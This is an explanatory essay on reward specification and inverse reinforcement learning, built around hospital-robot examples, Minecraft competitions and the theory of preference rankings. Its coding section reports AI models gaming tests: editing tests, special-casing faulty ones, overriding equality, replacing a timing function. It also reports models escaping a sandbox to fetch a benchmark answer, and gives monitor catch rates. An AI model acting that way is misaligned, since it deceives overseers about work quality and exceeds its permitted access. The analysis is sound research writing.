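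Rewards that are equivalent in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another, as Rawat and Rust explain. The choice between them therefore doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the robot to walk the porter's route, but it can matter when the building changes. Suppose a back staircase also leads from the pharmacy to the ward and is worth 2 under both reward functions. The porter never uses it, because the landing route is worth 8. Then the door to the landing jams. Under the original rewards, each push at the door gives a reward of −1, so a robot takes the stairs. Under the new rewards, if the 17 is for the action of going forward, a robot can stand at the jammed door and collect 17 for every push.

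If the reward of 17 is for arriving on the landing, the theorem about potentials guarantees that the robot takes the stairs. But the porter's pushing and arriving always happened together on ordinary days, so the records cannot show which of the two the reward is for.

Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. One method learned a reward that depended on the training conditions, and its agent failed completely when the researchers disabled two of the robot's legs. A second method, which estimates the potential separately from the reward, produced an agent that learned to crawl. The proof that the second method recovers the true reward applies only to environments without randomness and rewards that depend on the state alone.

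### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The example of the porter and the engineer has been simple so far because the porter always did what was best by his own standards. Real people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) accounts for this by dividing a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning ability and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

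A nurse always sends the delivery robot through the service corridor instead of the waiting room. She may be a rational planner with a reward function R that penalises disturbing patients. She may also be an anti-rational planner, who always picks the worst option by her own standards, with the reward function −R. In that case she wants the robot to disturb patients but always picks the route that avoids it. Or she may be an indifferent planner, who sends the robot through the corridor whatever her reward function is, with a reward of zero for everything. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, but a machine built to help her would keep out of the waiting room in the first, drive through it as often as possible in the second, and could do anything in the third.

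A rational planner with reward function R makes the same choices in every setting as an anti-rational planner, which minimises its reward, with −R. Watching a nurse work in a new hospital wing therefore would not show which kind of planner she is. Nor would asking her, because speech is also behaviour and an anti-rational nurse would misdescribe her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour. They add that whatever policy a machine then follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

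Nobody seriously thinks the nurse is anti-rational, and the obvious reason is that the idea seems needlessly complicated. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference does not pick out the right pair of planner and reward.

The complexity of a planner-reward pair is measured here by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program that describes a pair can produce the nurse's policy with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that describes the policy needs only a few more instructions to describe an indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The indifferent pair is therefore about as simple as any pair can be. A pair's anti-rational counterpart is also about as complex as the pair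 itself, because changing one into the other takes little more than two minus signs.

The pair that most people would accept as true has to include more detail, such as the strength of each of the nurse's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce such details and also classify them as errors. A preference for simplicity will favour the indifferent pair if these details make the true pair longer.

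This last step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. The nurse's behaviour presumably comes from her goals and her ways of thinking, so the shortest program for her policy may well contain both. The indifferent pair would then be slightly longer than the true one, because its program would have to compute her real decisions and then discard the reasons behind them.

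The result about minus signs still holds despite this objection, because even if the true pair is the shortest of all, its anti-rational counterpart is only a few bits longer. A few bits can matter. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable one. A language with a built-in instruction for choosing the worst option would favour the anti-rational nurse. So if an engineer gets the sensible answer from a preference for simplicity, that answer is partly a result of the language they chose.

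### Assuming that people are roughly rational

In practice, researchers assume a planner. The usual choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person chooses better options with exponentially higher probability:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over all the options the person could have chosen. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

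If β is 1 and the corridor route is worth 2 more to the nurse than the waiting-room route, she takes the corridor with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. An engineer who sees her choose it on 88 of 100 trips can work backwards to the difference of 2. He could equally conclude that the difference is 1 and β is 2, because only their product affects her choices.

The assumption removes much of the ambiguity. A nurse with a constant reward would choose each route about half the time, so choosing one route on 88 trips in 100 is strong evidence against a constant reward. The model also excludes an anti-rational nurse, who would need a negative β. But the ambiguity from potentials remains, because the count of 100 free numbers in a hospital of 100 places already assumed a person who chooses in this way.

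Rawat and Rust report that the model, in an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes held back from training. They also show that economists derived the same formula by assuming that people choose the best option every time, and that their choices look random only because the researcher cannot see everything that matters to them. But an engineer cannot determine from the formula whether the nurse's 12 trips through the waiting room were mistakes or whether the room was empty on those days. The difference matters because a robot that serves her should avoid repeating her mistakes but respect her good reasons.

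### When the model of error is wrong

Random errors average out over many observations, but habits and biases do not. If the nurse uses the waiting room out of habit, each further trip raises the probability that a Boltzmann model assigns to her liking it.

Steinhardt and Evans use procrastination to show how a wrong assumption about rationality can distort inferences about what someone wants. Alice has nine days to write a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or never, since waiting has a small drawback and no benefit. An inference program modelled Alice as rational apart from random errors. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it on the last day, the program explained all her behaviour as highly random, and its estimate of how much she cared returned roughly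 to its starting value.

Another program, used for comparison, allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give too much weight to immediate costs compared with later ones. With the same data but a better account of how people put things off, this program never became confident that Alice didn't care.

Wrong assumptions about what a person knows can be just as misleading. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, similarly warns that a learned reward can show the effects of whatever the researcher left out, including travellers' beliefs and the constraints travellers face.

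A program can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that infers that the person loves boring work will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A program that correctly infers the goal could do better, but according to Steinhardt and Evans, even small errors about the plan could bring its accuracy below 99%. An engineer who picked the more accurate program would then choose the one that is badly wrong about the person's values.

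Mathematical work supports their concern. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that methods which assume perfect rationality tolerate no error in that assumption, whereas the Boltzmann model tolerates several kinds of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the Boltzmann model has the wrong value of β, the inferred reward still ranks policies in the right order. But none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world, and an engineer is unlikely to know the nurse's discount factor exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

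### Watching the same person in different environments

An engineer who can change the environment can learn far more than one who watches a fixed routine. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh describe a procedure in which a person starts in one place and can either stay there or move to a reference place whose reward is set at 0. The engineer adds a known bonus or penalty for staying.

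Suppose the landing is worth 0.3 to the porter, and the experimenter knows only that the value lies between −1 and 1. With no bonus the porter stays, so the value is at least 0. With a penalty of 0.5 he leaves, so it is at most 0.5. With a penalty of 0.25 he stays, so it is at least 0.25. Each task halves the range, and after ten tasks it is 0.002 wide. The experimenter can test every place in the same task, so a larger hospital does not need more tasks. Because the bonuses are in known units, the procedure also determines the scale of the reward.

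Few hospitals would agree to this. In a more realistic version, tasks arrive in any order, and the person corrects the machine only when its plan is clearly worse than their own. Amin and colleagues prove that the machine will then make at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown quantities in the reward and ε is the loss the person will tolerate. In the worst case, any method will make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. If the same task keeps coming back, the machine may never learn the reward, but it can avoid harm by copying the person.

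Cao and colleagues similarly conclude that, if a person chooses with some randomness, their behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines their reward up to an added constant. Both results depend on an assumed planner, the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour. An anti-rational porter, who disliked bonuses but always chose what he liked least, would stay and leave on exactly the same occasions, so the experimenter must assume that he wants bonuses.

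*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in a single environment determines the reward only up to potentials and changes to the reward in situations that the person never meets. The proof covers both finite and continuous sets of states and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity is inherent in the problem, so a better algorithm cannot remove it.

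More information about the reward itself can rule out some of the possible reward functions. A common method is to choose an *anchor action* in each state, whose reward the researcher already knows. In the table above, staying on the landing has a reward of −1 under the original function and −3 under the new one. If the engineer knows that the true reward is −1, he can discard the new function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the idea to a wider class of known relations between rewards and simplifies the calculation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction that used quitting as the anchor, assuming that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on.

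A wrong anchor gives a wrong reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly, so the data don't show the error. However, Rawat and Rust point out that some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward function that fits. An engineer who needs only those predictions doesn't have to identify the reward.

### Treating many kinds of behaviour as choices

People also reveal what they want in ways other than demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a common way to interpret all such evidence. The engineer specifies the set of options the person chose from and a rule, called a *grounding*, that maps each option to a robot trajectory. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of the person's choice under each possible reward function.

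For example, suppose the nurse presses the robot's stop button as it enters the waiting room. She could have done nothing and let the robot complete its planned trip, but she chose a trajectory in which it stands still from that moment on. The robot can infer that standing still is better than what it was about to do, and apply this to later trips. When someone is instead asked to pick the better of two trajectories, the options are those two trajectories. Jeon and colleagues even treat a neat row of shoes by the front door as evidence about the reward, because somebody must have made the effort to arrange them.

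Combining such sources can rule out reward functions that demonstrations alone would not. But the engineer usually has to guess which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person is not very skilled, and their best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes they could have produced any movement, including a perfectly level one, it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

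Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming that people can do less than they actually can. In their analysis, a robot that overestimates a person's abilities can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing. Their own method compares the demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, most of which spill even more coffee, so the robot correctly infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

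### Stating what counts as a mistake

In both the procrastination and coffee examples, the program did better when researchers gave it information about how people fall short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some information of this kind is necessary. They call it a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about which rewards are likely or what counts as reasonable behaviour that observation alone cannot supply. People routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. An engineer could try to write some of them down and use data to fill in the rest.

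This seems a promising approach for well-studied errors. Most people would accept that Alice wanted to finish her paper and that putting it off was a mistake, but they agree less in other cases. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If the nurse sends the robot the long way round to spare a single patient on crutches, one engineer may model this as excessive caution and another as kindness. Their robots will take different routes, and observing more of her choices may not reveal which engineer is right.

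## Why most activities have no outcome a program can score

If the engineer and the nurse settled every question about her values and agreed on what a good delivery is, someone would still have to write a program that assigns a number to what happened. For most activities, nobody knows how to write that program, even when everyone involved would recognise a good result.

According to *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a written formula falls short of what its designer wants because simple equations may not capture a complex goal, machines struggle to learn when a goal takes many decisions to reach, and machines meet situations the designer did not foresee.

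These difficulties suggest four conditions that a written reward has to meet:

1. A program can read the evidence of success.
2. The evidence arrives in time for the agent to learn from it.
3. The evidence covers everything that matters.
4. The score stays tied to the goal when an agent pushes hard to raise it.

The delivery robot's original reward function was incomplete because it had no term for the patients. A program would have had trouble scoring such a term, since it can track the robot's position but not whether the patients minded the robot.

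When an agent receives a single reward after a thousand decisions, it has to work out which of them earned it. Engineers often add rewards for intermediate steps, but these can keep the agent from pursuing the real goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate step leads the agent to stay there, because moving on to the real goal would earn a large reward once, followed by a long stretch that earns little.

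A score can stop being a fair measure of an activity once someone tries to increase it. According to Rudner and Toner, a captive dolphin in Mississippi learned that its handler would reward it with fish for bringing in rubbish. It hid rubbish in a corner and tore off small pieces to earn more fish, so the number of pieces no longer showed how much it had cleaned. Similarly, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a software agent in the video game Minecraft that used a glitch to collect the reward for making a crafting table without making one that worked.

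Five activities meet the conditions to very different degrees:

| Activity | Can a program read the evidence? | Does it arrive in time? | Does it cover everything that matters? | Does the score survive hard pushing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a given theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding task with tests | Yes | Yes | In part | Often not |
| Taxi ride | Mostly | Yes for speed, no for safety | No | No |
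| Washing a bedridden patient | In part | In part | No | No |
| Condolence letter | Only the text | Rarely | No | No |

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is a proof written in a language so precise that a program can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, add them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrite the sum as 2(m + n), which is even because it is twice a whole number. The program accepts the proof only if it finds a rule that permits each step, regardless of the proof's length, author or elegance.

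In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a formal proof language, and no referee could read that much. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the next day after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

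All four conditions hold for machine-checked proofs. The evidence is the text of the proof, and a computer can check it much faster than a person could. Whether the theorem follows depends only on that text. However hard an agent optimizes for a pass, it can get one only by finding a valid proof, unless the checker has a bug. The reward is still sparse because an unfinished proof earns nothing, but the checker also shows which step failed, and the agent can use that to repair its attempt.

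A proof checker can score exactly whether an agent has proved a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement is the intended one and whether it is worth proving. If somebody defines "even" wrongly when writing down a theorem, the checker will certify a theorem about something else, so a mathematician has to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what it should. The checker would also accept a proof of 1 + 2 = 3 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so an agent that earned a point for each new theorem could produce millions of sums. Mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis because of what it implies about prime numbers, and a checker does not measure that kind of importance.

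Developers of language models have relied heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that rewards from exact checks worked well in mathematics and coding but exposed a "verification gap" in open-ended tasks, where no program could determine whether an answer was correct. Written criteria called rubrics are one attempt to fill this gap.

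### Code that passes its tests

Programmers check their work with tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. A test of a function that recognises prime numbers might check that it returns "true" for 7. A computer can run hundreds of tests in minutes, and the results are easy to read.

But the tests cover only part of what the programmer wants. Nobody can test every possible input, and a function can pass every test while being slow, insecure or so tangled that the next programmer cannot change it. An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 cheated on its research tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. One way was to replace the function that measures time, which made the scoring program's results wrong.

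It is hard to measure how often models cheat, because a cheat that passes the tests looks like a success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by taking coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. One version changes a single expected answer, so a test might pass only if the code reports that 7 is not prime. Another keeps the correct test and adds a second one that contradicts it. The models are told to follow the instructions when the tests conflict with them, and not to modify the tests. A solution that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so the share of tasks a model passes is its cheating rate.

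GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of tasks that involved fixing real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained programming problems with one wrong expected answer. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that counted the test's calls to a function so that it could return different answers to the same question. A few changed the meaning of "equals" so that any comparison came out true.

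Even in a realistic setting with clear instructions, then, models can pass the tests on most tasks without following the instructions. The rates don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. These models are from 2025, and newer ones can go further to get a score. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, running without their usual safeguards for a test, broke out of their closed environment and into Hugging Face's servers to fetch the solution to a benchmark task.

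An obvious reply is that developers should write better checks and guard them more carefully. Zhong and colleagues tried several such changes, and some worked very well:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Short problems | From 92% to 1% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Real software projects | From 66% to 54% |
| An option to stop and report a faulty task | Real software projects | From 54% to 9% |
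| Hiding the tests | Real software projects | Near zero |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. They did not improve the test, so their effect depends on how well the model obeys. The same instructions brought o3 down only to 33% on the short problems. Giving the model the option to report a faulty task also worked for o3, bringing it from 49% to 12%, but did much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

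Hiding the tests worked because a model can hardly produce the wrong answer a test requires if it cannot see the test. But the models also did worse on the original tasks, which could be solved honestly, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. Zhong and colleagues also had language models look for cheating in the records of each attempt. These monitors caught 86 to 89% of cases on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on the real software projects.

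Better checks therefore make cheating much rarer, but they help least on the large, realistic tasks where developers need them most. Even perfect protection against cheating wouldn't make a test suite measure qualities it has no test for, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code.

### Taxi rides, washing and condolence letters

Within minutes of a taxi ride, a program can have data on the route, the time, the fare, how hard the driver braked and how many stars the passenger gave. Safety is harder to measure, because crashes are so rare that a reckless driver may go years without one. An engineer could penalise hard braking instead, but a driver who worked only to avoid the penalty would sometimes brake too gently. Star ratings can also be influenced by drivers who learn to ask for them, and they leave out the effects on other road users, such as a cyclist who had to swerve.

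Washing a bedridden patient is harder to score, although nurses do it every day and can usually tell when a colleague has done it well. Sensors can measure the water's temperature and the sponge's force but not whether the patient felt ashamed, and a patient who cannot speak may not be able to report pain. Skin damage from rough handling may show only days later, after several other people have washed the same patient. A reward for low contact force alone would favour a robot that barely touches the patient, while one for removing dirt would favour hard scrubbing. An engineer can combine the two, but then has to decide how much pain is acceptable to remove a given amount of dirt.

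A program can check that a condolence letter has the right name and a decent length, but the letter's purpose is to comfort someone. That person may read it once, put it away, and be glad to find it again a year later, when the agent has already written thousands of other letters. Part of the letter's value also lies outside the text. The same words can mean a good deal from an old friend who sat up late writing them and almost nothing from a company that sends them to every bereaved customer. A reward function based only on the text must give both letters the same score.

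People teach one another to drive, wash patients and write letters, and they correct mistakes when they see them. But they do this by showing and judging particular cases, while a reward function has to give the right number for cases that nobody has looked at yet.

### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) studied this difficulty in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things in a world of blocks. It set four tasks, each described in a paragraph of English. Three of them were to find a cave, to make a waterfall and take a scenic photograph of it, and to build a pen in a village and lead in a pair of animals that could breed. The hardest was to build a house in the style of the other village houses without damaging the village. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent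 threw a snowball to take its photograph, and the view at that moment counted as the picture.

The organisers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks but no reward functions, having deliberately chosen goals that a program could not easily recognise. For the house task, suppose an engineer starts by rewarding each block the agent places. The agent can then earn reward by stacking planks in a field. If the engineer also requires walls and a roof, the agent can build a sealed box. If the materials must also match those of the neighbouring houses, the agent can use the right materials but build the box on top of somebody's crops. The engineer can add a rule against each of these, but has no way to know when the list is complete.

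People judged the entries instead, by watching videos of two agents attempting the same task and picking the one that did it better. A rating system similar to those used in chess then turned thousands of these choices into scores. Shah and colleagues called the difficulties of human evaluation an "unavoidable evil", since any other measure would probably have needed the formal definition that the tasks were meant to avoid.

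Ten teams entered all four tasks in the first competition. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that little progress was visible on the house-building task and that even the best agents found caves much less often than people do. The third-placed team tried to learn the missing reward by training a model to predict which of two short clips was better. The model was right more than 80% of the time on every task, but training an agent on its scores brought no visible improvement. Because the team was short of time, it had generated the comparisons automatically, always preferring a person's clip to an agent's. The model could therefore do well by distinguishing people's clips from agents', without learning much about what makes a good waterfall.

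The second competition attracted 63 teams, who could start from a model already able to move around the game. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning team, GoUp, scored 0.73 on the final scale, compared with −1.35 for an agent that acted at random and 2.17 and 2.43 for two expert players. GoUp trained programs to recognise things such as caves and animals, and wrote scripts by hand for much of the rest.

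*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) analyses the judges' answers to more detailed questions. GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as people did, but the judges rated its choice of location and its photograph poorly. A program that only checked for falling water would have missed most of the difference between the agent and people. Milani and colleagues used simple counts to describe how people played, such as right mouse clicks as a stand-in for blocks placed. They warned against training agents on these counts because agents could easily exploit them.

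By October 2026 learned agents had improved a good deal on two of the four tasks. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, compare their own agent with earlier ones by the share of attempts that succeed:

| Task | Best learned agent, 2026 | GoUp, the 2022 winner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 91% | 36% | 95% |
| Make a waterfall | 45% | 36% | 100% |
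| Build an animal pen | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| Build a village house | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The agent uses no reward function. A model trained on videos of people playing generates a short video of what should happen next, and a second model determines which keys and mouse movements would produce it. The progress came from imitating people, so nobody had to write a formula to score how beautiful a waterfall is.

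GoUp got its 91% on the house by following a fixed sequence of actions written in advance. In 2022 the judges scored its houses 1.11, far below the two human players, who scored 2.28 and 2.34. A house could evidently count as a success and still look much worse than one a person built.

Not all the zeros in the table reflect a missing reward. A program could probably check most of what matters about an animal pen, such as whether the fence is closed and two cows are inside. The agents seem to fail at this task because it takes many steps, and better control of the game may be enough to solve it.

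A goal with a clear outcome allowed a different group of agents to get much further. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. They succeeded after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The server's log recorded the win, so nobody had to watch a video to decide whether the dragon was dead. The agents could also read the dragon's health during the fight, which helped one of them notice that crystals on nearby pillars kept healing it. This is not a fair comparison with the building tasks, because these agents controlled the game through written commands instead of a screen and mouse.

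Programs can score some open-ended tasks too. *MCU* (2023) presents an automatic method that agrees with human ratings of such tasks in Minecraft 91.5% of the time. This suggests that a trained model can use more of the evidence than a handwritten rule can. The result does not show that the agreement would last if an agent were trained for a long time to raise the score.

### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

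Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, an incomplete reward function fails to do good overall, whatever the engineer chooses to include in it. Under those conditions, a robot rewarded only for cleanliness could get the patient clean and still do no good overall.

In the model, a person cares about several quantities and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one quantity only by reducing another. The robot's reward rises with some of the quantities and doesn't depend on the rest, and the robot maximizes that reward.

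Suppose a robot looks after a patient who cares about cleanliness and comfort. Zero of either is neither good nor bad, and negative comfort is pain. The robot has 4 units to divide between them, but it can raise cleanliness above 4 by making comfort negative. An amount x of either is worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ to the patient, so each extra unit is worth half as much as the one before, and each unit lost hurts twice as much as the last. The robot's reward counts only cleanliness.

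| Cleanliness (the reward) | Comfort | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 + 0.94 = 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 + 0 = 0.94 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.97 − 1 = −0.03 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.98 − 3 = −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | 1.00 − 15 = −14.00 |

At first the robot does what the engineer hoped, and the patient is better off. An engineer who stopped watching then would conclude that the reward function works. After the second row, the reward keeps rising while the patient becomes worse off, and the further comfort can fall, the worse the final result is.

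The theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Its key assumption is that for any level of value, however low, the set of possible states worth at least that much to the person is *compact*. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If the assumption holds, and a quantity missing from the reward can fall far enough, the robot will end up below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the assumption fails, there is an incomplete reward that does not guarantee this outcome.

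Even in the highest-reward state among those worth at least the chosen level, the robot can give up a little of a quantity that the reward ignores and use what this frees to raise one that the reward counts. This increases the reward, so the state with the highest reward overall must be worth less than the chosen level. In the example, a patient whose comfort has fallen to just above −1 still gets a tiny positive value from the bath, but the robot earns more reward by taking away a little more comfort.

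Several changes to the assumptions would avoid or delay this result. If the robot's motors are too weak to hurt anyone, comfort cannot fall below 0. The final value is then 0.94, so the robot's work leaves the patient no better or worse off. A softer sponge might improve both cleanliness and comfort, which in effect enlarges the budget, but a robot that kept increasing cleanliness would eventually use up the increase. The result also requires the robot to optimise without limit. A weaker robot that stopped at 2 units of cleanliness would do better than a stronger one, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting how hard a system optimises for this reason.

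Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two other remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything its reward does not mention. In the example, the patient starts with 4 units of comfort and the budget is used up, so the robot could not wash the patient. If comfort started at 2, the robot could raise cleanliness to 2 and bring the value to 1.50. It would also have to recognise and protect quantities that nobody had listed, which is much of the original problem.

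The other remedy is to keep changing the reward. When the patient is dirty and comfortable, the first unit of cleanliness is worth 0.5 and the unit of comfort lost is worth about 0.06, so the engineer should reward cleanliness. As the robot works, the amounts of cleanliness and comfort become more equal, and it should stop when there are 2 units of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps of this kind help the person, provided that the reward always includes the quantities that matter most at that moment and the robot gives something up only when it gains something the reward counts. Without that last condition, the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

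Changing the reward in time requires someone who can see how the patient is doing. A nurse at the bedside might notice a grimace and stop the robot after two units. If the engineer has only the robot's sensors, and they measure cleanliness but not comfort, the bath in the last row of the table will look like the robot's best so far.

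## Why goals resist being added up into a single number

Suppose the hospital has sensors that accurately measure how clean the patient is, how much the washing hurts, how late each dose arrives and how many people step aside for the delivery robot. A reward function must still combine these measurements into one number at each step, and the agent then adds up those numbers. Some goals cannot be expressed this way, however good the sensors are.

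Bowling and colleagues worked out which goals can be expressed as rewards that add up to a single number. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Because chance affects what happens, the ranking also covers gambles, such as a 90% chance of a quick delivery and a 10% chance of a late one. This turns the reward hypothesis into the mathematical question of which rankings have a reward function and a discount that always give the better policy the higher expected return.

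### Five conditions on a goal

The ranking has to meet five conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated the first four in the 1940s as conditions for rational choice under risk. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which concerns time.

*Completeness* means that, for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being equally happy with an apple or a banana is compatible with completeness, since it is a case of indifference. A person violates completeness if they cannot say whether a year abroad would be better than a year caring for a parent, but would not call the two equal either.

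*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. The flat-hunter who takes the cheaper flat, but chooses the larger one if the rents are within $60 of each other, can have such preferences. Suppose flat A costs $900 a month and has 40 square metres, B costs $950 and has 50, and C costs $1,000 and has 60. This person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Amos Tversky produced circles like this in the laboratory in 1969, using gambles that differed slightly in their odds and prizes.

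*Independence* requires that your preference between two gambles not depend on a part they share. Bowling and colleagues describe two coins that both pay chocolate on tails. On heads, one pays an apple and the other a banana. If you prefer apples to bananas, you should prefer the apple coin whatever the chance of heads, because the chocolate is the same either way. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a case in which many people violate this condition. They prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice the two options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Changing that shared result should not change which option people prefer, so no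 set of values for the prizes reproduces both choices.

A workplace rule can break independence too. Suppose the hospital wants fast deliveries but lets the robot cross the waiting room on at most half of its trips. Without discounting, a trip through the waiting room is worth 7 and a trip through the service corridor is worth 5. The hospital prefers a robot that always takes the corridor to one that always crosses the waiting room, because the second robot breaks the rule. Now suppose each robot's route depends on a fair coin, with tails sending it through the corridor and heads leaving it on its usual route. The second robot now follows the rule and earns 6 on average, against 5 for the first, so the hospital prefers the second. An engineer cannot enforce this rule with a fixed penalty for each trip through the waiting room. With a penalty below 2 the robot always crosses, and with a penalty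 above 2 it never does. With a penalty of exactly 2 both routes are worth the same, so the reward does not limit crossings to half of the trips.

*Continuity* requires that if you like chocolate best, then bananas, then apples, some gamble between chocolate and an apple is exactly as good to you as a banana. A nurse who believes that saving time never justifies any risk to a patient's life rejects this condition, because she would refuse such a gamble at any odds. Her ranking is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no single number can represent such an ordering. A large penalty only approximates it. If a robot's reward is −1,000,000 for a death and +1 for a saved minute, it will still take a one-in-two-million risk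 of killing someone to save a minute. However, a robot that followed the nurse's rule strictly might never leave the pharmacy, since every trip carries some risk, and she presumably accepts a small risk herself when she drives to work.

The fifth condition applies when the same step t comes before two different futures, A and B. If u is the number that represents a history's place in the ranking, then

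u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

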